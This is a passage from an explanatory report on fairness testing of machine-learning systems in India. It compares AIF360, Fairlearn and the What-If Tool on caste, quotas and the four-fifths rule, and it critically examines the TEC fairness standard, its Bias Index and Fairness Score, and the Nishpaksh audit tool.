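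The Act exempts research and statistics if the work meets official standards and nobody uses the data to make decisions about particular individuals. Comparing approval rates by caste might qualify. Using Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer probably wouldn't, because it needs each new applicant's group to decide on that person's loan. The distinction is largely untested because the rules under the Act date from November 2025 and gave organisations 18 months to comply with most duties.

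Darapaneni and colleagues contrast this with the European Union's AI Act, which expressly permits some use of sensitive data to detect bias. In their view, the closest Indian equivalent to a duty to test private systems is a rule for large data-handling organisations designated by the government, which must check that their algorithms are unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The rule doesn't specify a metric or a group.

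### More than one privileged group

AIF360 defines a privileged group as one with a historical advantage, which fits dominant castes because they have had one for centuries. But AIF360's basic metrics divide everyone into two groups, while caste has many ranks.

Suppose a bank approves 60% of dominant-caste applicants, 45% of applicants from Other Backward Classes and 25% of Dalits, and the last two groups apply in proportion to their population shares (40 to 17). If the user declares the dominant castes privileged, AIF360 pools the other two groups and calculates a combined approval rate of 39%. The reported gap is then 21 points, although the gap for Dalits is 35. If the user instead treats the largest of the three groups as privileged, the reference group might be the Other Backward Classes, whom the law classes as disadvantaged.

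A person can also be privileged in one respect and disadvantaged in another, like a dominant-caste woman or a Dalit man. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of a Dalit woman in rural Bihar, one of India's poorest states, and warn that a model can pass separate tests for caste and gender while selecting too few women like her. Fairlearn and the What-If Tool can show results for such combinations without requiring the user to define a privileged group, and AIF360 can do so with its `intersection` function.

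Nawale and colleagues avoided the choice in another way. They had models choose between two identities in the same situation and used the results to compute Elo ratings, a chess system in which players gain points for winning and lose them for losing. They ranked identities separately for positive and negative situations. If a model picks a group more readily as the pickpocket than as the prizewinner, the model is biased against that group, whichever group ranks highest. None of the three toolkits has a ready-made function for this.

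### People whom the data miss or misdescribe

At the time of the study by Sambasivan and colleagues, half of all Indians had no internet access, and the excluded half consisted mainly of women, rural people and Adivasis. A fairness metric can't count people who never enter the data. Suppose two communities each have 1,000 creditworthy adults. In one, 600 apply for a loan through a bank's app. In the other, only 200 have a suitable phone and apply. The bank approves half of the applicants from each community:

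| | First community | Second community |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy adults | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants | 600 | 200 |
| Loans | 300 | 100 |
| Selection rate among applicants | 50% | 50% |
| Share of creditworthy adults with a loan | 30% | 10% |

Demographic parity and equal opportunity both hold among the applicants, yet people in the first community are three times as likely to get a loan. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend taking base rates from the census and the National Family Health Survey instead of the training data. AIF360 and Fairlearn users can weight each person so that a sample matches census proportions. But weights can't represent a group with no members in the data, and they don't explain why people didn't apply.

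Some data is also attributed to the wrong person. Women often borrow phones, and male heads of household sometimes answer surveys on women's behalf. One interviewee had found that women took out loans in male relatives' names to avoid what they saw as bias in credit scoring, and then repaid them. Suppose 100 loans are in men's names, but women took out 40 of them and repaid 38, while men repaid 48 of the other 60. The records would show that men repaid 86% of their loans, when men actually repaid 80% and women 95%. All three toolkits would use the 86% figure, and a model trained on these records could not learn that the women repaid more often.

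The choice of features can also favour people with plenty of data. According to Sambasivan and colleagues, popular lending apps counted phoning one's parents every day, having more than 58 contacts and playing car-racing games as signs of good credit. Interviewees said such models were designed with middle-class men in mind. They also worried about safety apps whose mostly middle-class users mark areas as dangerous. These users tended to mark slums and Dalit and Muslim areas, which could lead to heavier policing there.

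A list of protected attributes can miss the most important group. India's Aadhaar system identifies people by biometrics such as fingerprints and uses no information about caste or class. Many people need it to collect subsidised food. Darapaneni and colleagues cite surveys in two states in which authentication failed in roughly a tenth to a third of transactions. Failures were concentrated among elderly people, disabled people and manual labourers with worn fingerprints.

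Fairlearn's approach suits this case. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* defines unfair behaviour by its harm to people, whatever the cause or intent, so a fingerprint reader can be unfair even if no one was prejudiced. Fairlearn's *How to talk and write about fairness in AI*, a style guide for contributors, advises them to consider more than demographic and legally protected groups. MetricFrame could compare failure rates by occupation, but only if someone had recorded the occupations of the people the reader rejected.

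### The four-fifths rule

The legal threshold used most often in fairness toolkits is 0.8, or four-fifths. It comes from guidelines that US federal agencies use in employment cases. The agencies compare the selection rate of each race, sex and ethnic group with the highest group's rate, and they generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that hires 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants has a ratio of 0.60, which is below the threshold.

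Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that computer scientists have turned this rule of thumb into the definition of a much larger legal idea. In US law, disparate impact concerns practices that put a protected group at a disadvantage even if nobody intends it. A case goes through several stages:

1. The person complaining chooses a relevant population for comparison, shows a disparity with a suitable statistical test and links it to a particular practice.
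2. The employer or lender can defend the practice as a business necessity.
3. The parties may then examine whether another practice would serve the same purpose with less discrimination.

AIF360's disparate impact ratio covers only part of the first stage. It treats the people in the dataset as the relevant population, but the choice of population can decide a case. A case about firefighters in Brooklyn, for example, could compare them with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Watkins and colleagues add that courts give more weight to statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.60, below the four-fifths threshold, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 65% of the time. If it hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82, above the threshold, but chance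 alone would almost never produce such a large gap.

The original four-fifths rule also compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, whereas AIF360's basic metric pools the unprivileged groups. Suppose a firm hires 60% of applicants from group A, 58% from group B and 30% from group C, and B has three times as many applicants as C. If A is the privileged group, the pooled rate for B and C is 51%, so AIF360's ratio is 0.85, above the 0.8 threshold. The firm would still fail the four-fifths rule because the ratio for C alone is 0.50.

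AIF360's code doesn't enforce a limit, but Watkins and colleagues found the 0.8 bound in its graphical tutorial and in a notebook on medical spending. The notebook states that this condition is "typically desired" for fair predictions:

1 − min(DI, 1 / DI) < 0.2

DI is the disparate impact ratio, so the condition requires a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. The agencies wrote the rule for hiring, which is unrelated to medical spending. The legal article *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* calls the rule a crude test that will flag some harmless practices and miss some harmful ones. It warns of further problems when developers optimise a model to pass such a test.

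Of the seven tools that Watkins and colleagues examined, only Fairlearn neither suggested an 80% threshold nor used a legal name for the ratio. Weerts and colleagues say that Fairlearn's documentation avoids legal terms because fairness is related to anti-discrimination law but distinct from it. According to Fairlearn's guide, the 0.8 threshold can also give users an unjustified feeling of legal safety. However, the guide still uses "equal opportunity", a term with a legal history, and mentions "disparate impact" as another name for demographic parity. Watkins and colleagues also found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn and, finding none, took 0.8 from AIF360.

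The law behind the number has also become less secure in the United States. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to repeal their disparate-impact regulations, and the Justice Department repealed its own without public comment. The group advocates for civil rights and opposes the change. The order doesn't repeal the employment statute under which workers themselves can sue.

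A ratio of 0.8 has no special legal force in India. The constitution prohibits the state from discriminating by caste, but Darapaneni and colleagues report that no Indian court has applied this ban to a model. Yet their book describes disparate impact as "statistical parity by another name", a confusion that Watkins and colleagues criticise. India's TEC standard for rating AI fairness has a procedure separate from the American four-fifths rule.

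### Separate cut-offs and reservations

All three toolkits can set a different threshold for each group, which may be illegal in the United States, where the toolkits come from. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who used Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer to set a lower pass mark for one race on such a test would be doing what the Act forbids.

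An American employer can therefore face a legal claim over a gap and another over trying to close it. Fairlearn's guide cites the *Ricci* case as an example. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates would have been promoted. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour.

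U.S. government bodies must also follow the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) found support for both group and individual fairness in Supreme Court decisions. The court has said that the law should treat people in similar situations alike, which counts against applying different thresholds to people with the same score. It has also said that a law isn't unconstitutional merely because it affects one race more than another, so a large demographic parity difference is not enough to prove a constitutional violation.

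Methods such as reweighing and exponentiated gradient don't need to know a new applicant's group, so they avoid explicitly applying different standards to different groups when making decisions. They still use group membership in training, so they reduce the legal risk but may not remove it.

India's constitution, by contrast, permits reservations, which are quotas in education and public employment for Dalits, Adivasis and other disadvantaged groups. Sambasivan and colleagues describe them as a way to repair centuries of subordination, and nearly all their interviewees discussed them as a possible technique for algorithmic fairness. Quotas range from 30% to 80%, depending on the policy. An institution that fills reserved places with a lower cut-off may be following the law.

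But a quota is different from demographic parity. A quota fixes a group's share of the places, while demographic parity depends on how many people apply. Suppose a college has 1,000 applicants for 100 places and must reserve 15 places for Scheduled Castes. It fills all 15, and to keep the example simple, no Scheduled Caste applicant wins an unreserved place:

| | 100 Scheduled Caste applicants | 300 Scheduled Caste applicants |
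|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, Scheduled Castes | 15 of 100 (15%) | 15 of 300 (5%) |
| Selection rate, everyone else | 85 of 900 (9.4%) | 85 of 700 (12.1%) |
| AIF360's disparate impact ratio | 1.59 | 0.41 |
| Places for Scheduled Castes under demographic parity | 10 | 30 |

In both cases, the college meets its quota but fails the test in AIF360's notebook. In the first case, enforcing demographic parity would cut the number of Scheduled Caste students from 15 to 10 and break the quota. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that where reservations apply, the test should be compliance with the quota instead of parity.

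MetricFrame can count the people selected from each group, and the user can compare these counts with the quota. AIF360's deterministic reranking comes closer to a ready-made solution because it deals with the representation of groups in a ranked list. But Sambasivan and colleagues note that undergraduate admissions in India can involve hundreds of programmes at dozens of institutions. Setting one threshold per group can't handle these admissions, because a joint system matches students to places using their test scores, ranked preferences and several quotas.

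Reservations don't permit a private bank to set thresholds by caste. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, the constitutional ban on discrimination by the state applies to most private scoring only if parliament or a state legislature passes a law to extend it. A bank that wanted to use ThresholdOptimizer with caste would need legal advice, which none of the toolkits can provide.

### How Western is the software?

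In *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that fairness testing presents Western values as universal. They say evaluators use Western demographic categories, test on datasets from Western settings and often treat the majority's results as the standard for everyone else. They want communities to help define fairness and to have the right to refuse an AI system. Their position paper reports no experiment.

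Sambasivan and colleagues report that of 138 papers at the field's leading conference in 2019 and 2020, only a handful mentioned a non-Western country, and just one dealt with such a setting in depth. They also trace terms such as "disparate impact" and "equal opportunity" to US law.

All three toolkits accept any category the user supplies, so the software is less restrictive than this criticism suggests. In the AIF360 paper, Bellamy and colleagues name caste and religion as protected attributes alongside race and gender, and six of the 18 people who wrote it worked in IBM's laboratories in New Delhi and Bangalore. The claim that demographic parity requires Western categories is wrong about these tools, because the formula works the same way for Dalits and Brahmins as for Black and white Americans.

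The criticism applies better to the toolkits' sample data. The first version of AIF360 came with seven datasets, none of which records caste. Five are American: the Adult census data, the COMPAS criminal records and three versions of a medical spending survey. The other two cover German borrowers and customers of a Portuguese bank. The What-If Tool's walkthrough also uses the Adult data, and Fairlearn's guide uses American hospital records. From these examples, users learn to look for race, sex and age in complete tables that already include the attribute.

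| What an Indian user may need | What the software allows | What defaults, samples and tutorials leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Caste as the protected attribute | All three accept it | A sample dataset with caste |
| Separate results for many castes | Fairlearn and the What-If Tool by default; AIF360 with newer functions | AIF360's basic metrics pool the unprivileged castes |
| An audit without recorded caste | All three accept guessed groups | A method for guessing caste or correcting for wrong guesses |
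| A check against a quota | Users can count the people selected from each group | A ready-made quota metric |
| A comparison with the whole population | AIF360 and Fairlearn accept weights | Population figures and people who never applied |

The software allows all of these uses, but an Indian user has to do more of the work than an American who follows the tutorials. This matters most for beginners, who are the most likely to use a toolkit uncritically. An Indian sample dataset with several castes, missing values and a quota would help them more than another fairness metric.

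Sambasivan and colleagues warn that making only the model fair can be "window dressing". This is their strongest objection, and better examples wouldn't answer it. People may have no way to appeal a decision, and engineers from privileged castes may not recognise the harm. Researchers outside the company or government department often can't get the data or even the model's decisions. One interviewee asked, "What happens when you don't have the output?" None of the three toolkits can test a model without its output.

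## India's fairness standard and the Nishpaksh tool

India has an official procedure for testing whether AI systems are fair, and the government has funded a tool to carry it out, called Nishpaksh (Hindi for "impartial"). The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical body of the Department of Telecommunications, published the procedure in 2023 as standard 57050:2023. The standard focuses on tabular data and supervised models, which learn from cases with known outcomes, so lenders and employers could use it, not just telecom companies.

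Avinash Agarwal, a telecom official, co-wrote the paper that introduced the standard's two scores, several later papers about the standard, and the paper that presents Nishpaksh.

### The three steps

Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, summarize the assessment:

1. The organisation fills in a detailed questionnaire about possible sources of bias in its data, its model and the setting where the model operates. The answers place the system at high, medium or low risk, which helps to determine how much test data it needs and how large a gap is acceptable.
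2. The organisation chooses fairness metrics that suit the use, such as the statistical parity difference or the equal opportunity difference, and sets thresholds for them.
3. Testers measure the gaps between groups and try the system in various scenarios. They combine the metrics into a Bias Index for each protected attribute and a Fairness Score for the whole system.

The questionnaire can reveal problems that no metric shows. *A Seven-Layer Model for Standardising AI Fairness Assessment* (Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022), published a few days before TEC released its draft, contains similar checklists. They cover, for example, how old the data are, whether every section of society appears in the data, and how the developers decided on their tolerance for bias. A lender whose app reaches few women or rural people would have to consider that gap before anyone computed a selection rate. But a questionnaire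 works only if the people who fill it in know the answers and give them honestly.

### The Bias Index and the Fairness Score

The formulas come from Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*. The Bias Index measures how far a set of metrics is from its ideal values:

Bias Index = √[Σ (M − M′)² / n]

M is the value of a metric, M′ is its ideal value (0 for a difference and 1 for a ratio) and n is the number of metrics. The Fairness Score combines the indexes of all m protected attributes:

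Fairness Score = 1 − √[Σ (Bias Index)² / m]

A system with no gaps has a Bias Index of 0 for every attribute and a Fairness Score of 1. In their experiments, Agarwal and his co-authors used five metrics, two for the training data and three for the model's predictions. For the bank in the earlier examples, assuming its training data have the same base rates as its test data, the calculation is:

| Metric | Value | Ideal | Squared distance |
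|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference, training data | −0.10 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Disparate impact ratio, training data | 0.80 | 1 | 0.0400 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0400 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Average odds difference | −0.15 | 0 | 0.0225 |

The squared distances add up to 0.1225. Dividing by 5 and taking the square root gives a Bias Index of 0.157. If the bank tests only this attribute, its Fairness Score is 0.843.

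Agarwal and colleagues count a system as fair if its Fairness Score is at least 0.9, and as unbiased for an attribute if the Bias Index is at most 0.1. The bank fails both tests. To justify the tolerance of 0.1, the researchers cite the American four-fifths rule, which they read as allowing a gap of 20%, and add that the tolerance can be narrower or wider depending on the use. But the four-fifths rule concerns a single ratio in hiring, and it doesn't justify a tolerance of 0.1 for an average of five different metrics.

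The disparate impact ratio often dominates the Bias Index because it tends to be further from its ideal value than the differences are. In the original Adult census data, the index is 0.186 for race, 0.311 for sex and 0.495 for marital status, and the Fairness Score is 0.646. The ratio alone accounts for 93% of the squared total for race and 60% for marital status. Without it, the index for race would fall to 0.057, which is a pass. In a dataset of health insurance customers, Agarwal and colleagues report no significant gender bias, but the low ratio raises the index to 0.112 and lowers the Fairness Score to 0.888, so the dataset fails the test they propose.

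Including the training data can also make a model look better than it is. In one experiment, the researchers resampled German Credit so that men and women had the same share of favourable outcomes, then trained a new model:

| German Credit, by sex | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference, training data | −0.085 | 0 |
| Disparate impact ratio, training data | 0.882 | 1 |
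| Gap in true positive rates | 0.068 | −0.089 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0.133 | 0.167 |
| Average odds difference | −0.101 | −0.039 |
| Bias Index, all five metrics | 0.104 | 0.086 |
| Bias Index, the three model metrics only | 0.104 | 0.112 |
| Fairness Score | 0.896 | 0.914 |

The system goes from a fail to a pass although both error gaps have grown. The average odds difference shrinks only because the two gaps now have opposite signs and partly cancel. With about 150 people in the original test set, the changes in the error gaps may be noise. The improvement in the training data is guaranteed, though, because resampling sets those two metrics to their ideal values.

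The Fairness Score also averages over attributes, so testing a system on more attributes where it does well can raise its score. Suppose the bank also tests for sex and age and finds no gaps. Its Fairness Score rises from 0.843 to 0.910 and it passes, although it treats groups A and B exactly as before. The separate Bias Index of 0.157 would still show the problem, so a certificate should print every index beside the score.

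Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that someone could choose the privileged groups to get a favourable result. The ratio makes this easier because its distance from the ideal value of 1 depends on which group is labelled privileged. If the unprivileged group's rate is a quarter of the privileged group's, the ratio is 0.25, which is 0.75 from the ideal. Swapping the labels makes the ratio 4, which is 3 from the ideal, and the Fairness Score for that attribute becomes negative.

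Their formulas also divide each attribute into one privileged and one unprivileged group, so using them for caste creates the same pooling problem as AIF360's basic metrics. They test each attribute separately because testing combinations is difficult, so the two scores can also miss a gap that mainly affects Dalit women.

### Voluntary, with possible exceptions

The TEC standard is voluntary, and TEC presented it that way from the start. Agarwal and Nene (2025) write in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* that India has no AI-specific law, only a national strategy and a set of principles. However, TEC predicted in its consultation notice, reproduced by Communications Today, that fairness checks would become a legal requirement for AI used in government services or by courts.

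A voluntary standard could become hard to avoid in at least two ways. According to the draft, regulators in some sectors might require a certificate from an outside auditor. If India's central bank did this, lenders would have to get one. Government departments could also make a fairness rating a condition for buying a system, as Agarwal and Agarwal suggest.

The possibility of compulsory audits worried software companies. BSA, a lobby group whose members include IBM and Microsoft, set out its objections in *The Telecom Engineering Centre's Draft Standard on Fairness Assessment and Rating* (2023). It supported voluntary assessment but wanted TEC to limit the standard to high-risk systems and drop the prescriptive rules on scoring. It also wanted companies to assess themselves. BSA argued that AI auditors had no agreed criteria, training or professional body, so the quality of audits would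 vary and probably depend on the price. It added that giving auditors sensitive data creates a privacy risk.

These were reasonable concerns in 2023, but BSA's members would also benefit from avoiding outside checks. A company that assesses its own system has a reason to choose metrics and groups that make it look fair. Agarwal and Nene argue that self-certification is not enough for accountability. They report a proposal for universities to set up assessment laboratories, because universities are less likely to have commercial conflicts of interest. TEC kept the scores in the final standard.

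India's software industry association, nasscom, changed its position during the consultation. In March 2022, it argued that fairness was too unclear a concept even for a voluntary standard (nasscom, 2022). It pointed out that no Indian government body had adopted an official definition, and that ideas of fairness differ between cultures. It also distinguished between giving everyone the same resources and giving people the resources they need to succeed, a distinction that a metric rewarding equal treatment may not capture.

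By February 2023, nasscom (2023) had called the draft a good approach but doubted that one standard would suit every sector. It recommended adding worked examples and having financial regulators set up sandboxes where companies could test products before release. It also suggested that TEC try the standard on the government's own systems, such as Digi Yatra, which uses face recognition at airports. Digi Yatra would have been a demanding test because the standard focuses on tabular data rather than images. Finally, nasscom proposed a label showing each product's Fairness Score. The label would be easy to understand, but the bank in the example could put 0.910 on it without mentioning the gap between groups A and B.

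### Extending the standard to images and text

Agarwal, Kumar and Nene want to extend the standard to images, text and generative AI. For images, they suggest tabulating visible attributes, such as a person's apparent age or sex, and checking how often each appears. Testers could also check whether a model trained on one set of images works on another, and use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction.

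Their methods for text include the Word Embedding Association Test. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar numbers. The test checks, for example, whether "engineer" is closer to "he" than to "she". Another method swaps "he" and "she" throughout a set of test sentences and compares the model's performance on the two versions. For large language models, testers could also compare how positively the model writes about different groups, or the probabilities it assigns to two sentences that differ only in the group they mention.

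Some of these methods require access to a model's internal numbers, which companies that rent out language models often don't provide. An outside auditor can swap words and compare the generated texts without that access. This test also fits the Bias Index well because the ideal difference between the two versions is zero. A saliency map has no such ideal value, so TEC would need another way to include it in a score. The swap test could cover caste if testers changed surnames instead of pronouns.

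TEC's method has started to spread beyond this standard. In late 2024, TEC was consulting on a voluntary standard for the robustness of AI in telecom networks and digital infrastructure, according to *MeitY and DoT working on projects for fair AI development*. Agarwal and Nene report that a study group at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, lists the Bias Index and the Fairness Score in a draft on testing voice chatbots.

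The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2025) is a draft that adopts an international technical report word for word. The report covers ways to measure bias at every stage of a system's life, from data collection to use. Companies could use the draft together with India's fairness standard, but a certificate would have to state which of the two the auditor followed.

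### The argument for a national tool

IIIT Delhi, a technical university, developed Nishpaksh in association with TEC. It is a web dashboard that takes users through the questionnaire, the choice of metrics and the tests, then produces a report. Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026), in *Nishpaksh*, argue that India needs it because existing toolkits have four gaps:

1. They do not follow any national certification standard.
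2. They evaluate models but cover little of the rest of a system's life cycle.
3. Their thresholds are generic and not adjusted to the context.
4. They do not produce reports that are ready for certification.

Therefore, they conclude, India needs its own tool that implements the TEC standard.

The first premise is true of AIF360, Fairlearn and the What-If Tool, none of which has a TEC mode, but this affects the paperwork more than the calculations. AIF360 has a function for each of the five metrics in the bank's table, and Fairlearn users can compute them with MetricFrame. The two scores then take only a few lines of arithmetic. The toolkits' different sign conventions don't affect the scores because the formula squares every distance, but the user still has to put the unprivileged group in the numerator of the ratio.

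The second premise is partly true. AIF360 can measure and correct training data as well as models, and Fairlearn's guide discusses social context and monitoring. Neither has a questionnaire like the one in Nishpaksh, which covers seven areas: data, model, pipeline and infrastructure, interface, deployment, human oversight and the system as a whole. Users rate the risk in each area from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), so the questionnaire's coverage of the life cycle relies on their judgment. For example, a question about whether a website is hard for disabled people to use may prompt someone to check, but Nishpaksh doesn't measure this itself.

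The rating scale also needs work. The form has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", but the published criteria include a "medium-high" level and no "very high" one. The standard has only three levels. Most of the criteria describe how carefully the developers worked, so a hospital's triage model and a film recommender could both be rated "low" risk if their developers were equally careful. By contrast, BSA quotes passages from the draft standard that tie high risk to people's safety and their eligibility for benefits. One of Nishpaksh's criteria for "high" risk is that error rates differ significantly between groups, which the user may not know before the tests in the third step.

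The existing toolkits leave the choice of threshold to the user, apart from the 0.8 in some AIF360 tutorials, so it is misleading to call them generic in this respect. However, they lack a procedure for making that choice. Nishpaksh users answer questions about the model's purpose and sector. Prakash and colleagues mention healthcare and recruitment as sectors with different risks but do not give a threshold for either, so it is hard to judge whether the procedure leads to better choices than a thoughtful user would make alone.

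The fourth premise is the strongest. None of the three toolkits produces a complete audit report, so an auditor who wants one in TEC's format has to write it. Nishpaksh fills in the standard's template with the answers, metrics, charts and scores.

| Part of the assessment | AIF360 or Fairlearn | Nishpaksh |
|---|---|---|
| Risk questionnaire | No | Yes |
| Group fairness metrics | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence intervals | Fairlearn only | Yes |
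| Procedure for choosing thresholds | Advice in Fairlearn's guide | Yes, by purpose and sector |
| Bias Index and Fairness Score | User adds the formulas | Yes |
| Report in TEC's format | No | Yes |
| Algorithms to reduce a gap | Yes | No |

The premises support the need for a questionnaire, a threshold procedure and a report template. But they don't show that India needed a separate tool, because an add-on to Fairlearn or AIF360 could provide all three. According to Agarwal and Nene, the government's own project aimed either to build a new tool or to customize existing open-source ones. They name the two combined scores as a key feature that other tools lack, but these are the easiest part to add.

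A separate tool can offer a dashboard for people who can't program, and it avoids depending on AIF360, which has had no release since April 2024. But Nishpaksh still relies on foreign open-source packages, since IIIT Delhi built it with scikit-learn and Streamlit, a library for web dashboards. Guidance on reducing bias is planned for a later version, so for now a bank that fails the assessment would have to use another toolkit to fix the problem.

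The paper's comparison with other toolkits is also unreliable in places. It repeats the mistaken claim that AIF360 relies on IBM's cloud, and it says Fairlearn has no corrections beyond "reweighting and constraints", although Fairlearn also offers adversarial training and a correlation remover. Prakash and colleagues have an interest in the conclusion. Agarwal works for the department that issued the standard and helped invent its scores, and IndiaAI, an initiative of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, funded the work. The paper discloses the affiliation and the funding. They are a good reason to want an independent test, though they don't make the argument wrong.

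### A test on American data

Prakash and colleagues tested Nishpaksh on COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants. They say the tool accounts for Indian attributes and looks for proxies, and they name caste, region and economic background as particular concerns. COMPAS has no information about caste or Indian regions, so the experiment can't show whether Nishpaksh handles them well.

They trained three logistic regression models. The baseline had a fairness constraint meant to enforce demographic parity. The other two had no constraint, and used race-related or gender-related features. The last three rows of this table are calculated from the published figures:

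| | "Fair" baseline | Race-biased model | Gender-biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 0.187 | 0.106 | −0.287 |
| Normalized disparate impact | 0.753 | 0.368 | −0.699 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.226 | 0.094 | −0.368 |
| Average odds difference | 0.176 | 0.074 | −0.273 |
| Equalised odds, as published | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.273 |
| Equalised odds, from the stated formula | 0.352 | 0.148 | 0.546 |
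| Bias Index, measured from the baseline | 0 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Bias Index, measured from ideal values | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

Here, the normalized disparate impact is the privileged group's selection rate divided by the unprivileged group's, minus 1. Prakash and colleagues write that it ranges from −1 to 1, but it has no upper limit. Selection rates of 60% for the privileged group and 20% for the unprivileged group would give 3 − 1 = 2.

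The baseline is not fair by these metrics. Its parity difference and ratio together imply selection rates of about 44% and 25%. The race-biased model's rates are closer to parity, at about 39% and 29%. Prakash and colleagues nevertheless describe the baseline as close to ideal parity and the other models as noticeably worse. They don't state whether the baseline figures compare races or sexes, but a 19-point gap is far from parity either way. The constraint may have failed, or the table may contain a mistake.

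The equalised odds figures contain a clear error. The stated formula adds the absolute gaps in true and false positive rates. For the baseline, the true positive gap is 0.226 and the average of the two gaps is 0.176, so the false positive gap must be 0.126. Equalised odds should therefore be 0.352, but the paper gives 0.176. In all three columns, the published figure is exactly half the correct one and equals the average odds difference without its sign, so the index counts one result twice. Calling AIF360's existing functions would have made this mistake less likely.

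It is also unclear which prediction counts as favourable. In the dataset description, 1 means that a person reoffended, but the fairness formulas treat a prediction of 1 as favourable, which would make a prediction of reoffending the favourable one. The results make more sense if the researchers reversed the coding before computing the metrics, because men would then get the favourable prediction less often than women, as they do in Bellamy and colleagues' analysis of COMPAS.

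A more serious problem is the definition of the Bias Index. Agarwal's original formula measures the distance from ideal values, but the Nishpaksh paper measures it from the baseline model, so the baseline gets a perfect index of 0 however large its gaps are. The race-biased model gets 0.20, partly because it is closer to parity than the baseline. A model with no gaps would get 0.38, making it appear nearly twice as biased as the race-biased model.

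Measuring the index from ideal values changes the ranking. The race-biased model then has the lowest index, at 0.18, and the baseline has 0.38. The correct equalised odds figures would raise these to 0.19 and 0.40 without changing this ranking.

Measuring from a baseline would also defeat the purpose of a common score. Two auditors who trained different baselines could give the same bank different Fairness Scores, and neither score could be compared with another bank's.

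The standard does not seem to have this flaw. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene's summary describes the Bias Index as a comparison with "ideal fairness values" and refers to the original 2022 formula. If Nishpaksh computes the index as its paper defines it, it does not comply with the standard it was built for. Prakash and colleagues don't publish a Bias Index or Fairness Score for any of their three models, even though the abstract lists generating these scores among its achievements. Anyone using Nishpaksh for an audit should therefore first test it on a simple case, such as a model with no gaps, and check that the Fairness Score is 1.

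### Certificates, code and other Indian projects

IIIT Delhi has put the tool's code on GitHub, published video tutorials, and listed the tool on AIKosh, the national platform for AI resources. There is little sign, however, that organisations are using it for certification. Neither the tool's page nor the 2026 paper names a system that has received a fairness certificate. In their 2025 paper, Agarwal and Nene called India's certification system "evolving" and wrote that the plans for university laboratories were at an early stage and might need policy support.

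Under the 2022 certification procedure, an auditor checks the training data, runs the model on test data, computes the scores and issues a certificate, with periodic checks afterwards in case the model changes. If the developer refuses to share the training data, the auditor can skip that part, but the certificate must say so. Requiring this disclosure is sensible, but skipping the check also removes the disparate impact ratio from the index. In the Adult example, where that ratio was the main reason for the high index for race, a developer could get a better result by withholding the data.

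Nishpaksh is one of eight responsible-AI projects that IndiaAI selected in October 2024. A table from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, lists two others that deal with auditing. The university Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham is working with TEC on Track-LLM, a framework for testing the governance of AI systems. The civic technology group CivicDataLab is developing ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for audits that involve the public.

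The Press Information Bureau (2025) reported that IndiaAI chose five projects from more than 400 proposals in a second round. According to ETV Bharat, the projects include work on deepfake detection, generative AI evaluation and bias in AI models.

ParakhAI addresses the question of who decides what counts as unfair, which Nishpaksh leaves to the organisation being assessed. CivicDataLab's *ParakhAI* describes audits of high-risk systems, such as those that distribute benefits or punishments, and names caste and religion among the grounds for discrimination. People affected by a system would take part from the first consultation through to its assessment and could report unfair treatment or exclusion. The method would have to work for people with different languages, levels of digital literacy and access to smartphones. Their reports could reveal cases that datasets don't record, such as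 a woman who doesn't apply for a loan because the app is not in her language. CivicDataLab gives no figures on how many people have used the platform or what audits have found.

In February 2026, CivicDataLab held an event in New Delhi with a panel on public participation in AI evaluation. IT for Change's *Civic Data Sabha 2.0* reports that speaker Abhineet Nayyar criticised the reliance on companies to declare risks voluntarily. He argued that transparency alone would not build trust, and that the people affected must help design and assess the systems. His criticism of voluntary disclosure also applies to the TEC standard, since a company that expects a low Fairness Score can choose not to seek a certificate.

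## Fairness testing in Singapore and Brazil

Indian auditors often lack caste records and have to decide for themselves how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Comparing India with Singapore and Brazil helps show whether these difficulties are specific to India. Singapore has two officially backed testing tools, and Brazil has long-established racial categories but an unfinished AI law.

### Veritas, from principles to code

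In 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy* reprints them. Under the principles, firms that use AI or data analytics must not systematically disadvantage any individual or group unless they can justify the decisions, and they must justify using personal attributes as inputs.

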